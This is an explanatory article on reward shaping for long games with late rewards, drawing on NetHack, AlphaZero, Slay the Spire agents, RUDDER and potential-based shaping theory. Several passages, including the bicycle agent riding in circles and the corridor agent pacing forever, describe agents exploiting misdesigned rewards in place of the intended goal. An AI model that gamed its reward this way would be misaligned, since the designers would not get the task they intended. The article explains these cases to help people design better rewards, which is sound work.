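# Reward shaping for long games with delayed reward: intermediate rewards, game score as a proxy, and agents that choose their own goals

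## Why a late reward makes a long game hard to learn

Reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The designer rewards the result that matters, such as winning a game, and adds smaller rewards for things that seem to lead to it. These smaller rewards matter most when the result comes late. A game of noughts and crosses ends within nine moves, so a program playing at random wins some games and can learn from them. In a game that takes tens of thousands of actions to win, random play produces no wins in any realistic amount of time, so a program rewarded only for winning gets no reward to learn from.

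### Basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. The program that learns is the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment (in a game, the current position), takes an action, and receives a new state and a single number, the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action from what it has observed. An episode is one complete play of the game. The book's opening chapter, *Introduction*, identifies trial-and-error search and delayed reward as the features that most distinguish this kind of learning. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, and an action can change rewards that arrive much later.

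The agent tries to make its return as large as possible on average. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. If the rewards after some moment are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the return from that moment is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, each further step of delay takes a tenth off a reward's remaining weight. At γ = 1 all rewards count alike, however late they come.

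The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows its policy. A value function, usually a neural network in current systems, estimates this number for any state. A chess player who is a queen ahead has received no reward yet, but the position has a high value because such positions tend to end in wins. Agents that choose actions by value can therefore use a good value function in place of a reward that has not arrived. Long games are difficult largely because this function is hard to learn.

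### NetHack

NetHack is a single-player dungeon game, released in 1987, with a map drawn in text characters. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) describes how a player wins. The hero starts on the top floor of a dungeon, descends to the bottom, takes the Amulet of Yendor from a high priest, and carries it back up. The hero then leaves the dungeon for the Elemental Planes and goes on to the Astral Plane, where he or she must find the high altar of his or her own god and offer the Amulet there. Players call this ascending, and it is the only way to win.

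If the hero dies, even on the way back up with the Amulet, the player loses and starts again at the top of a different dungeon. The game generates most of its more than 50 levels at random, so a player hardly ever meets the same situation twice, and a memorised sequence of keystrokes is useless. The map shows only what the hero has seen, so a good policy also has to use information from earlier in the game.

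*The NetHack Learning Environment*, by Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, presented the software interface through which most learning programs play NetHack, and it gives an example of how the game's parts interact. Partway down, the hero has to get past Medusa, who lives on an island and whose gaze kills instantly. A towel tied over the eyes protects the hero, and a mirror turns the gaze back on her. The water around the island rusts armour and ruins scrolls, and it may hold a kraken that drowns the hero unless greased armour prevents it from getting a grip. Survival can depend on having picked up a towel many levels earlier, when it had no visible use.

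*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that none of the public competition's 631 submissions, which included learning agents and hand-written programs, came close to winning the game. Küttler and colleagues would consider their environment solved once trained agents could win, or "ascend", ten times in a row with randomly assigned characters in unseen dungeons. The research interface uses NetHack 3.6.6, while the current version is 5.0.0. LWN's *NetHack 5.0.0 released* (2026) lists more than 3,100 fixes and changes in the new version, so results on one version may not carry over exactly to another.

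Sources give quite different figures for the length of a NetHack game. Bruce, Anand and colleagues (2023) report in *Learning About Progress From Experts* that a full game takes even experienced players more than 30,000 actions and more than 24 hours. Hambro and colleagues give hundreds of thousands of steps for a winning game. Küttler and colleagues count turns, and give tens of thousands for a successful expert and hundreds of thousands for the average successful run. The first recorded win by a language model, in September 2026, took 37,140 turns, according to Kenny (2026) in *An LLM Beat NetHack*.

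Part of the spread comes from the units. In the research interface, an action, or step, is one keystroke, while a turn is one tick of the game's own clock. To throw a dagger, the player presses "t", then the letter of the dagger in the inventory, then a direction, which takes three steps and normally one turn. Reading a menu takes steps but no turns, and a single "move far" key, which sends the hero along a corridor until something gets in the way, can take many turns. There is therefore no fixed rate for converting steps to turns. Players also differ greatly in how directly they try to win. The calculations below use 30,000 steps, the low end of the range, and a longer game would make all the results worse.

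### Objective, reward and evaluation measure

The objective, the reward and the evaluation measure are easy to confuse. The objective is what the designer wants, which in NetHack is to ascend. The reward is the number the agent is trained to maximize. It may be 1 for an ascension and 0 for everything else, or something different, such as the rise in the game's score since the last step. The evaluation measure is the figure researchers report in their results.

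The three can differ for harmless reasons. Bruce and colleagues set their agents several tasks with a reward of 1,000 for reaching a target, then divided by 1,000 in the results table so that readers could compare tasks on one scale. Other evaluation measures never served as a reward. BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* page, part of a benchmark that tests language models on games, describes a progress measure built from records of human play. The measure is how often human players who got as far as the agent, judged by depth and experience level, went on to win. A model that reaches a point from which 2% of people win scores about 2%. This estimates closeness to the objective, assuming that a program at a given depth is in as good a position as a person there, which would be false for a program that simply ran down the stairs.

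In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto argue that the reward should specify what the agent should achieve, not how to achieve it. A chess program should be rewarded only for winning, and not for taking pieces or holding the centre, since it might otherwise learn to take pieces even when that loses the game. Reward shaping deliberately goes against this advice, because a reward that specifies the objective perfectly can still be impossible to learn from. This can happen in two separate ways.

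### Finding a reward at all

An agent cannot learn from a reward it has never received. If an agent must pass 20 stages to win a game, and random play passes each stage one time in 10, random play wins once in 10²⁰ games. Meta AI's *The NetHack Learning Environment to advance deep reinforcement learning* (2020) put training speed at hundreds of millions of steps a day on one high-end graphics processor. At 500 million steps a day, 10²⁰ games would take about 55 billion years on one processor, or 55,000 years on a million, even if each game took only 100 steps.

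Suppose the agent also receives a reward for passing each of the 20 stages. It earns the first reward after about ten games. If it then learned to pass that stage every time, it would earn the second after about ten more, and at that rate it would win after roughly 200 games. Real agents need many successes before they can repeat one reliably, so they would need far more than 200 games, but the total could still be far below the 10²⁰ needed without the stage rewards. The calculation also assumes that someone has picked the right stages and that learning one does not interfere with learning the next.

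One in ten is optimistic for NetHack. Bruce and colleagues gave their agents all 121 actions that the interface offers. Three random key presses match the sequence for throwing one particular dagger in one particular direction about once in 1.8 million tries. On four tasks from the early part of the game, the competing methods never collected any reward, even though the agents trained for a billion steps.

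A sparse reward is one that is zero on almost every step. The classic example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player scores no points until they get past ladders, a rope and a rolling skull to reach a key. Küttler and colleagues recount that methods that did well on other Atari games failed to learn this one, and it became the standard test for new ways of exploring.

*An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures how much knowing the agent's action changes the forecast of its return. It compares the distribution of all returns that might follow from a state with the distribution of returns that follow a particular action in that state. If the two differ, the agent can learn something from having taken the action. Under a sparse reward, a policy that acts at random will probably get a return of zero whatever it does.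 The two distributions are then identical, so no learning algorithm can use them to prefer one action over another.

### Tracing a reward back to its causes

Even if the agent wins once, it has a record of 30,000 actions with a single reward at the end, and it must work out which actions to repeat. This is the credit assignment problem. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) separates it from discovery with a small task in which an agent picks up a key, later uses it to open a door, and finds a reward behind the door. The agent must first reach the reward through exploration, probably by luck, and credit assignment must then work out from the record that the key mattered. The survey cites several studies in which standard algorithms struggled to learn from a handful of isolated successes, and it treats the minimum success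 rate a method needs to start improving as an open question. A single lucky win would therefore probably not be enough for the agent to learn from.

Learning gets harder as the distance between action and reward grows. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) formally defines this distance as the credit assignment length, and notes that if the reward comes only at the last step, T, the length is T for any policy. For NetHack with a reward only for ascension, the length is at least 30,000 steps. Over that many steps, many different explanations of which ones mattered fit the same final result, a point *SpikeCredit* (2026) makes about sparse rewards in general. If the winner picked up a towel, ate a lizard, prayed twice and walked in a circle on level 12, the win alone doesn't show which of these mattered.

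Most algorithms assume, as a rule of thumb, that actions close in time to a reward probably caused it. The basic method, temporal-difference learning, keeps an estimate of the value of each state. After every step, it adds the reward received to the discounted estimate for the new state, and moves the estimate for the previous state part of the way towards that sum. In the simplest version, the first win changes the estimate only for the state immediately before it. Each later game along the same path changes the estimate for one state further back, so a path of 30,000 states would need 30,000 passes. No two games of NetHack follow the same path, so the agent also depends on its neural network to apply what it learns about one state to similar ones. Faster variants use a reward to update estimates many steps back at once, but they introduce more of the noise described below.

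Discounting makes a distant reward even harder to learn from. At a discount factor of 0.999, a reward 30,000 steps away keeps 0.999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ of its weight, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴. If the value of the opening position also includes anything of ordinary size, a win worth 1 adds less to that value than the rounding error in the 32-bit arithmetic that neural networks commonly use. If the game also gives a reward of 1 for something minor that the agent can do immediately, the agent values that reward about eleven trillion times as much as the win. At a discount factor of 0.9999, the win keeps about 0.05 of its weight, which is small but usable.

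| Discount factor | Weight of a reward 1,000 steps away | Weight of a reward 30,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.00004 | about 10⁻¹³¹ |
| 0.999 | 0.37 | about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.9999 | 0.90 | about 0.05 |

Raising the discount factor to 0.9999 or 1 makes the return noisier, because it then includes the luck of many more steps. In NetHack every fight involves random rolls, every new level is random, and a learning agent also varies its own actions to explore. Pignatelli and colleagues note that the variance of the observed outcome grows with time for these reasons. If every step adds an independent random reward with the same variance, the variance of the return is proportional to 1/(1 − γ²), where γ is the discount factor. That is about 500 at a discount factor of 0.999 and about 5,000 at 0.9999, so the agent needs ten times as many games to measure the effect of one action equally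 well.

When the only reward is for winning, random variation in outcomes can hide the effect of a single choice. Suppose an agent wins half its games, and one choice on the first level raises its chance of winning from 50% to 51%. The agent would need about 20,000 games with that choice and another 20,000 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error. A game of 30,000 steps contains many choices with effects of about that size. Algorithms such as temporal-difference learning can reduce the noise by using their own value estimates in place of observed outcomes, but errors in those estimates then affect what the agent learns.

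### Sparse and delayed rewards

Researchers often use "sparse" and "delayed" interchangeably, which Pignatelli and colleagues object to. Either problem can occur alone, but NetHack with a reward for ascension has both, which makes the difference hard to see.

If only one button on a panel of 10,000 gives a reward, and the reward comes the instant the agent presses it, the reward is sparse but not delayed. The agent will press thousands of buttons without reward before it finds the right one. After that, there is no doubt about which action produced the reward, and the agent can keep pressing that button.

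In the opposite case, an agent chooses between two doors and then walks down a corridor for 1,000 steps. At the end it receives a reward of 1 if it chose the left door, regardless of what it did in the corridor. Random play earns the reward in half of all games, so the reward is easy to find. But the only action that mattered came 1,000 steps earlier, and an algorithm that gives most credit to recent actions will reinforce whatever the agent happened to do at the end of the corridor.

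*Learning-Guided Sparsification of Dynamic Graphs in Robotic Exploration* (2026) describes a practical case of this second situation. A robot maps an unknown space while a learned model decides which parts of its route map to discard. Success depends mainly on how much of the space the robot has covered by the end. Every run produces a coverage figure, so the model always has something to learn from, but it still had great difficulty learning which of its pruning decisions had helped. The researchers added small intermediate rewards for the knowledge gained immediately after each decision. These rewards reduced the problem without eliminating it, and the researchers describe them as critical to getting the model to learn a value function.

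## Rewarding only the win

The simplest reward for a game is a terminal reward, which the agent receives only at the end, for winning or losing. Sutton and Barto's advice to reward the goal and not the means amounts to an argument for it:

1. The designer wants the agent to win as often as possible.
2. If a win earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the policy with the highest average return is the one that wins most often.
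3. Under any other reward, a policy that wins less often may have a higher average return.
4. The designer should therefore reward only the win.

If an agent is rewarded only for winning, discounting can lead it to learn a strategy that wins less often. Suppose one strategy wins 60% of games in 10,000 steps, and another wins 90% of games in 20,000 steps. At a discount factor of 0.9999, the quick strategy has an average return of about 0.22 and the slow one about 0.12, so the agent would learn the quick one. Only a discount factor of 1 guarantees that the policy with the highest return is the one that wins most often.

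The danger from other rewards is easy to show with a real example. Slay the Spire 2 is a single-player game in which the player builds a deck of cards while climbing about 50 floors, and fights enemies with it. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaDefect*, trained agents to play it at the highest difficulty, where the player has to beat one boss at the end of each of the first two acts and two in a row at the end of the third. They used a discount factor of 1. For three of the game's six characters they paid these rewards, along with a small penalty for throwing potions away:

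| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Climbing about 50 floors, at 0.02 each | about 1.0 |
| Beating the first act's boss | 0.1 |
| Beating the second act's boss | 0.5 |
| Beating the first of the two final bosses | 1.5 |
| Beating the second, which wins the run | 4.0 |

A policy that always reaches the last boss and always loses to it earns about 3.1 per run. A policy that wins 40% of its runs and dies almost at once in the others earns a little over 2.8. The policy that never wins therefore earns more, even though more than half of the total reward is for winning. Both policies are extreme, and an agent that reliably reaches the last boss will probably beat it sometimes. Chen and colleagues consider the return closely tied to the win rate, but an undiscounted terminal reward avoids the problem completely.

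The argument for rewarding only the win shows which policy is best under that reward, but not that a learning algorithm will find it. To find it, the agent has to win often enough during training to tell better play from worse, a premise the argument leaves out.

### Why self-play makes wins common

The best-known programs trained on a terminal reward are AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games. AlphaZero applied the same approach to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it started from random play, given only the rules, and reached a superhuman level in all three games within 24 hours.

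Both programs learned through self-play, which means that the program plays both sides of every game. The training works as follows:

1. A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move, together with an estimate, v, of the final result. The estimate runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.
2. A search looks ahead from the current position. It uses the probabilities to choose which moves to examine and the estimates to judge the positions they lead to. The program then picks its move according to how much attention the search gave to each.
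3. When the game ends, the program labels every position in it with the result, z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win, −1 if that player lost, and 0 for a draw.
4. Training reduces the squared error (z − v)² and moves the network's probabilities towards the search's choices. The improved network then plays the next games.

The agent gets no reward for capturing a piece or surrounding territory. It can learn without such rewards because its opponent is exactly as strong as it is. Every game with a winner also has a loser, so the network trains on as many wins as losses from the start. Two programs that place stones at random in Go still produce a winner, because the rules count territory at the end. Random chess games mostly end in draws, but enough end in checkmate for the network to start learning to tell good positions from bad ones. The opponent improves along with the agent,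 so the win rate stays at about half.

Whether chess has sparse rewards depends on the opponent. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), Stockfish was the strongest chess program before AlphaZero. If a beginner program trained against Stockfish, it would lose every game and learn nothing from the results. Chess would then be a sparse-reward problem, even though its rules and reward were the same.

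Self-play helps the agent find a reward, but it does not remove the credit assignment problem. A game of Go lasts around 200 moves, and AlphaZero labels all of its positions with the same result, including those after the eventual winner's mistakes. Over millions of games, these errors largely average out. The search also gives the network something to learn from at every move, whatever the result. Go and chess have no dice or hidden cards, so the result depends on the moves alone. A NetHack game of 30,000 steps is about 150 times as long as a game of Go and full of random events, so its result would be much weaker evidence about any one action. OpenAI Five, a program for the long team game Dota 2, used intermediate rewards even though it trained by self-play.

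### Single-player games

Chen and colleagues say that Slay the Spire 2 differs from chess and Go partly because the opponent is the game itself, so an agent cannot train by self-play. The difficulty does not drop to match a weak player.

Information theory gives a rough measure of how much this matters. If an agent wins with probability p, the result of one game carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

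bits of information. At p = 1/2 this is 1 bit, the most that a win-or-lose result can carry. At p = 1/1,000,000 it is about 0.00002 bits, because the agent could have predicted the loss almost with certainty. A million such games carry about 21 bits in total, the same as 21 games between equals, and nearly all of it comes from the one win. These figures are upper limits on what the agent can learn about its play from the results, since part of each result is luck.

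If an agent trained with AlphaZero's method loses every game, its network learns to output −1 for every position. The search then rates all moves equally, so its choices depend on the network's initial probabilities and on chance, and training the network to imitate those choices improves nothing. More searching helps only if it can reach a win from the current position.

8e9f's *Amber Eye* describes an engine that learned the original Slay the Spire with AlphaZero-style methods. The engine plays one character, the Ironclad, at the game's highest difficulty with the optional last boss. It started with almost no knowledge of the game's mechanics and played about 13.8 million games in about a month of training on a desktop computer. At a win rate of one in a million, that many games would have produced about 14 wins.

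The trained engine, Amber Eye, won 90 of 100 sampled games, including 19 in a row. That result is compatible with a true win rate of about 83% to 94%. By comparison, Chen (2026) reports in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, that general-purpose language models win up to 20% of games at the hardest setting. Amber Eye had no access to the game's hidden random numbers, but it searched up to 262,000 positions per move, which took 30 to 60 minutes per game. It must have searched far less during training, when it played five games a second.

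Amber Eye's training combined reward shaping with AlphaZero-style learning from outcomes, so it doesn't prove that an agent can learn a hard single-player game from wins alone. The result does show that AlphaZero's combination of search and learning can work without an opponent, once the agent has some way of getting started.

AlphaDefect describes that start in more detail. Its agents learn without search, from the rewards in the table above and from practice fights with their own rewards. Early in training, the agent playing the Defect, the character on which Chen and colleagues developed their method, won only about 4% of its practice fights against the second act's boss. An agent that weak would hardly ever have won a full run, because it would also have had to get through the third act and its two bosses. It could still earn rewards for climbing floors and beating the first boss.

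Chen and colleagues at first rewarded the Defect for other things too, including health, upgraded cards and relics, which are items with permanent effects. They removed these terms in several steps for two reasons. Hand-designed rewards risk changing which policy is best, and when they replayed boss fights to check the terms, they found that the rewards overvalued upgrades and relics by factors of two to six. An agent trained on those numbers would give up too much for a relic. They kept the rewards for climbing floors and beating bosses, which have the advantage that an agent must do both to win a run.

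Very late in the Defect's training, Chen and colleagues also changed when the agent received its progress rewards. Over 300 network updates, they phased out the rewards given during a run and instead gave the withheld amount at the end, but only if the agent won. This kept the total reward for a win the same and cut the reward for a loss to almost nothing. The result is close to a pure terminal reward, so a policy can no longer earn more by losing late than another earns by winning. By that stage of training, the agent won often enough to learn from such a reward.

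The resulting network won 76.7% of its runs without search and 80.3% with search in the final boss fights. In runs uploaded by human players of all levels, the win rate was between 15% and 20% for the Defect and two other characters. But these figures are weak evidence about the effect of the terminal reward, because the agent had learned almost everything from rewards given during the run. The change began at update 164,606, and Chen and colleagues used the network from only 412 updates later as the starting point for the final version. They did not train a second copy without the change for comparison. The other five characters kept their progress rewards throughout and won between 62% and 74% of runs without search, but they differ from the Defect in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of the change.

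Whether a terminal reward is usable therefore depends on both the game and the agent's current skill. An agent that wins half its runs can learn well enough from a terminal reward, even if a beginner would learn nothing from it.

### Redistributing the final reward

Even an agent that wins half its runs has to work out which decisions led to the wins. A run with the Defect takes about 800 decisions, and the result is an unreliable guide to their quality because luck can let a player win after poor decisions or lose after good ones. Chen and colleagues cite a measurement for another character, at the lowest difficulty, in which the third act's boss accounted for 7% of the decisions but 59% of the losses. The mistake that caused such a loss may have happened in the fight itself, or dozens of floors earlier, when the player chose cards that were good against early enemies but useless against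 the boss.

One remedy is to handle decisions inside and outside fights separately. About 85% of the Defect's decisions take place in fights, and the rest are choices such as which card to add to the deck. Chen and colleagues started from a standard method that multiplies the credit for later surprises by 0.95 for every decision in between. If a fight takes 50 decisions, a card chosen just before it would get only about 8% of the credit for a surprise at the end. They therefore treated the choices outside fights as their own sequence, in which a whole fight counts as one step, so the card choice gets full credit for how the fight went. This seems sensible, but they did not test it separately from the rest of the system.

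Return redistribution is a more general remedy, because a model learns from the results of past games where the credit belongs. The method became known through *RUDDER* (2018), and works like this:

1. The agent plays a number of games and records each one with its final return, G.
2. A model learns to predict the final return from the part of the game played so far. The model needs a memory, because a towel picked up on level 3 may matter on level 22. Let g₀ be its prediction before the game starts and gₜ its prediction after step t.
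3. The agent receives the change in the prediction, gₜ − gₜ₋₁, as its reward for step t.
4. The agent trains on these rewards in place of the original one, plays more games, and the model learns from those as well.

When the rewards of a whole game of T steps are added up, every prediction except the first and the last cancels out:

(g₁ − g₀) + (g₂ − g₁) + … + (g_T − g_{T−1}) = g_T − g₀

By the end of the game the result is known, so the last prediction should equal G, and a final correction can make up any difference. The first prediction is the same for every game. The total reward is therefore G minus a constant, and if the discount factor is 1, the ranking of policies doesn't change. An agent can't increase its total reward by doing things that merely look promising. If it raises the prediction by 0.3 and then loses the game, the 0.3 is subtracted from its reward when the prediction falls.

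In the earlier example of the two doors and the long corridor, a well-trained model predicts 0.5 before the agent chooses a door. It then predicts 1 if the agent chose the left door, which earns the reward, and 0 if it chose the right. The agent now receives 0.5 or −0.5 immediately after choosing and nothing in the corridor, which removes the delay.

*RUDDER* includes two examples from Atari games. In Bowling, the player receives points only at the end of a turn, which can last more than 200 frames. The model moved the reward to the actions that steered the ball towards the pins. In Venture, the player scores by picking up treasure. The redistributed reward came when the player entered a room containing treasure, and grew as the player approached it. These examples are easy to check because anyone can see that steering the ball matters. In a game such as NetHack, it would often be hard to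 tell whether the model had put the reward in the right place.

The model can also be wrong, particularly when it has few wins to learn from. It learns what tends to come before a win, which may not be what causes the win. If ten recorded winners all happened to carry a brass lantern, the prediction might jump whenever the agent picks up a lantern. The cancellation above keeps the game's total correct, but the agent would still get the reward at the wrong moment and might need many games to learn that the lantern made no difference.

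Return redistribution replaces the original reward, whereas reward shaping in the strict sense adds to it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) uses this distinction to separate methods. If a designer kept the original reward and added the changes in a fixed prediction as extra reward, the prediction would be a potential function.

Return redistribution can only divide up a reward that the agent has already earned, so it doesn't help an agent get its first win. On the earlier panel of 10,000 buttons, an agent that has not yet found the right one has recorded only zero rewards. A model trained on that record predicts zero after every press. Because the prediction never changes, the redistributed reward is also zero, and the agent is no more likely to try the right button than before. The same would happen to an agent that started NetHack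 from scratch with a reward only for ascending.

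## Intermediate rewards that leave the best strategy unchanged

An agent that has never won needs some other reward to learn from, but an added reward can lead it to learn the wrong behavior. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. When they rewarded progress towards the goal, the agent learned to ride in circles. Riding towards the goal earned a reward and riding away carried no penalty, so the agent collected more reward with every lap, whereas reaching the goal would have stopped the rewards.

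A short corridor gives a numerical example of the same problem. The agent starts on square 0, walks through squares 1 and 2, and gets a reward of 1 when it steps from square 2 to the goal. The reward comes on the third step, so it is discounted twice. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81.

Now suppose the designer adds a bonus of 1 for every forward step. Finishing earns 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.52, because the last step brings both a bonus and the reward for the goal. Stepping back and forth between squares 0 and 1 forever earns a bonus on every second step, for a total of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 5.26, so the agent does better by never finishing.

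A penalty of 1 for every backward step almost removes the incentive to step back and forth. But the penalty comes one step after the bonus, so discounting reduces it by a tenth, and an agent that repeats the two steps forever still earns a discounted total of 0.53. An exact fix has to account for the discount.

### Potential functions

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found the general form of the fix. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the shaping reward

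F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

in addition to the task reward. In effect, the agent collects the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves. Ng and colleagues proved that adding this reward leaves the optimal policies, meaning those with the highest average return, exactly as they were.

In the corridor, suppose squares 0, 1 and 2 have potentials 0, 1 and 2, and the goal has potential 0.

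| Move | Task reward | Bonus of 1 per forward step | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square 0 to square 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 |
| Square 1 to square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 |
| Square 2 to the goal | 1 | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 |
| Square 1 back to square 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 |

With this shaping, finishing earns 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.81 × (1 − 2) = 0.81, the same as without shaping. Going to square 1 and back earns 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, however often the agent repeats it. Waiting on square 2 doesn't help either. Each step of waiting earns 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2, and over an endless wait these penalties cancel everything the agent collected on the way there.

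### Why the ranking of policies stays the same

The proof adds up the shaping rewards along a path. For a path of three steps through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The terms γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus. On a path of T steps, everything cancels except γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same is true of a game that never ends if the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, because γᵀΦ(s_T) then shrinks towards zero.

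Φ(s₀) is the potential of the starting state, so the agent's choices don't affect it. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's return by the same amount, and a policy that was better before is still better by the same margin.

The argument also works from any state in the middle of a game. Let Q(s, a) be the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible afterwards. With shaping, this becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). On square 2 of the corridor, stepping to the goal is now worth 1 − 2 = −1, and stepping back is worth 0.81 − 2 = −1.19. Stepping to the goal is still better by 0.19, as it was without shaping.

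Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the game, any change to the reward that isn't potential-based can make a worse policy optimal in some game. The only exception is multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant. Potential-based rewards are therefore the only added rewards guaranteed to leave the best strategy unchanged whatever the game's rules are.

In a particular game, other rewards may be harmless. Suppose the corridor pays a bonus of b for each forward step. From square 2, finishing earns 1 + b, while stepping back and forth forever earns about 4.74b, so finishing is better as long as b is below about 0.27. At a discount factor of 0.99 the limit falls to about 0.02, because stepping back and forth then earns much more. A designer who knows the game this well can work out a safe bonus, but nobody can do the same calculation for NetHack. *Invariance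 in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

### The end of the game

The cancellation leaves the potential of the final state, so this potential must not depend on how the agent played. Researchers usually set it to zero for every ending. Bahrpeyma credits Grześ (2017) with showing that an agent can otherwise learn a different solution.

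Suppose a designer uses the current dungeon level number as the potential for NetHack, with a discount factor of 1 and a reward of 1 for ascending. If a dead hero keeps the potential of the level where it died, an agent that runs down to level 10 and dies there earns 9, while a careful agent that dies on level 4 earns 3. Both amounts are larger than the reward for winning, so the agent learns to rush downward. If death has a potential of zero, each agent loses everything it gained by descending when it dies, and total reward differs between games only by whether the hero ascends.

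The same condition would fix the flaw in the Slay the Spire 2 rewards from the previous section, where a policy that always lost to the last boss earned more than one that won 40% of its runs. If the rewards for floors and earlier bosses were changes in a potential that fell to zero at the end of every run, the policy that always lost would earn 0 and the other would earn 1.6, which is 40% of the 4.0 reward for winning.

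Bahrpeyma notes that when a neural network supplies the potential, the designer has to set it to zero at the end of the game, because it is not automatically zero there. With a discount factor of 1, the game must also end. Otherwise an agent could reach a state with a high potential and stay there, and the intermediate reward it gained on the way would never be subtracted.

### Initial values and the ideal potential

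Shaping rewards help even if they add up to the same total for every policy, because they arrive early and a learning agent acts on its estimates long before those estimates are accurate.

Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), made this precise for agents that keep a table of estimated action values. Imagine two such agents with identical experiences. Agent A receives potential-based rewards and starts with every estimate at zero. Agent B receives only the task reward, but starts with the estimate Φ(s) for every action in state s. After a step that earns task reward r, agent A changes its estimate in proportion to

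r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γQ_A(s′, a′) − Q_A(s, a)

If agent B's estimates equal agent A's plus the potential, this is the same as

r + γQ_B(s′, a′) − Q_B(s, a)

which is agent B's own correction. The two agents therefore make the same updates, and their tables always differ by exactly Φ(s). They also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing the estimates within a state, since adding the same number to all of them doesn't change which is highest.

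A potential is thus a first guess at how good each state is. NetHack has far too many states for a table, and Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that the equivalence carries over to neural networks. A designer can still use shaping rewards to give a network such a guess.

This also explains a limit on how much shaping can do. If agent B never receives a task reward, its guesses gradually shrink to zero. Agent A is in the same position, because every policy has the same return in a game that it always loses. For shaping to help, the guesses have to lead the agent to a task reward before they shrink to zero.

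The best possible guess is the true value of each state under optimal play. In the corridor these values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If the designer uses them as potentials, the task and shaping rewards for every correct step add up to 0. Stepping back gives a total of −0.17 from square 1 and −0.19 from square 2. The agent can then recognise a mistake from the next reward instead of waiting for a delayed one. In a game with random events, the same holds on average. Slides from Brown University (2024) therefore recommend a potential close to the optimal value function.

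But the agent does not have this function. If a designer could compute it for NetHack, there would be little need for training, because the agent could simply choose the actions with the highest value. In practice, designers use rough substitutes, such as a count of the remaining pieces in chess or the dungeon level in NetHack. How much these help depends on how closely they follow the true values.

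### Poor potentials and unfinished learning

The theorem guarantees that the best policies stay the same, but not that an agent will find them quickly. A potential that is highest in a dead end will repeatedly send the agent there. Brown University says the harms of a bad potential include wasted exploration and slower learning, but regards the damage as limited because the optimal policy is still optimal. This guarantee helps somewhat in a small grid, where the agent eventually tries everything. It doesn't help a NetHack agent that spends its entire training exploring the wrong part of the dungeon.

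The size of the potentials also matters in practice, although the theorem holds for any size. In the corridor, an agent on square 2 loses 1 by entering the goal but loses only 0.94 by standing still for six steps. An agent that looked at most six steps ahead would prefer to stand still, and it would need to look seven steps ahead to see that waiting is worse. Using the true values as potentials avoids this problem because entering the goal then earns 0.

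Neural networks add further complications. Bahrpeyma cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko (2025) in which adding the same constant to every potential measurably changed how well shaping worked, even though in theory this should not change which policy is best.

The theory on how much shaping speeds up learning covers only special cases. According to Bahrpeyma, Laud and DeJong (2003) explain the benefit of shaping by the number of decisions between an action and a reward that reveals something about it. When this number is small, they show that learning time depends on the size of a critical region of the game rather than the whole game. Gupta and colleagues (2022) proved that certain choices of shaping, combined with a method of exploring new states, reduce the experience an agent needs. A designer could not use either result to predict whether a given potential will help in NetHack.

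### Potentials that change during training

Since a good potential resembles the value function, an obvious idea is to improve the potential as the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) showed that the cancellation still works if the shaping reward is

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

where Φₜ is the version of the potential in use at step t. The agent must pay back the same number on leaving a state that it collected on arriving. If the designer pays out a potential of 1 when the agent reaches a square and then charges 3 when it leaves, the terms no longer cancel, and the agent learns to avoid the square. Devlin and Kudenko also extended the result to several agents learning at once. There, correctly paired potentials preserve the game's Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone.

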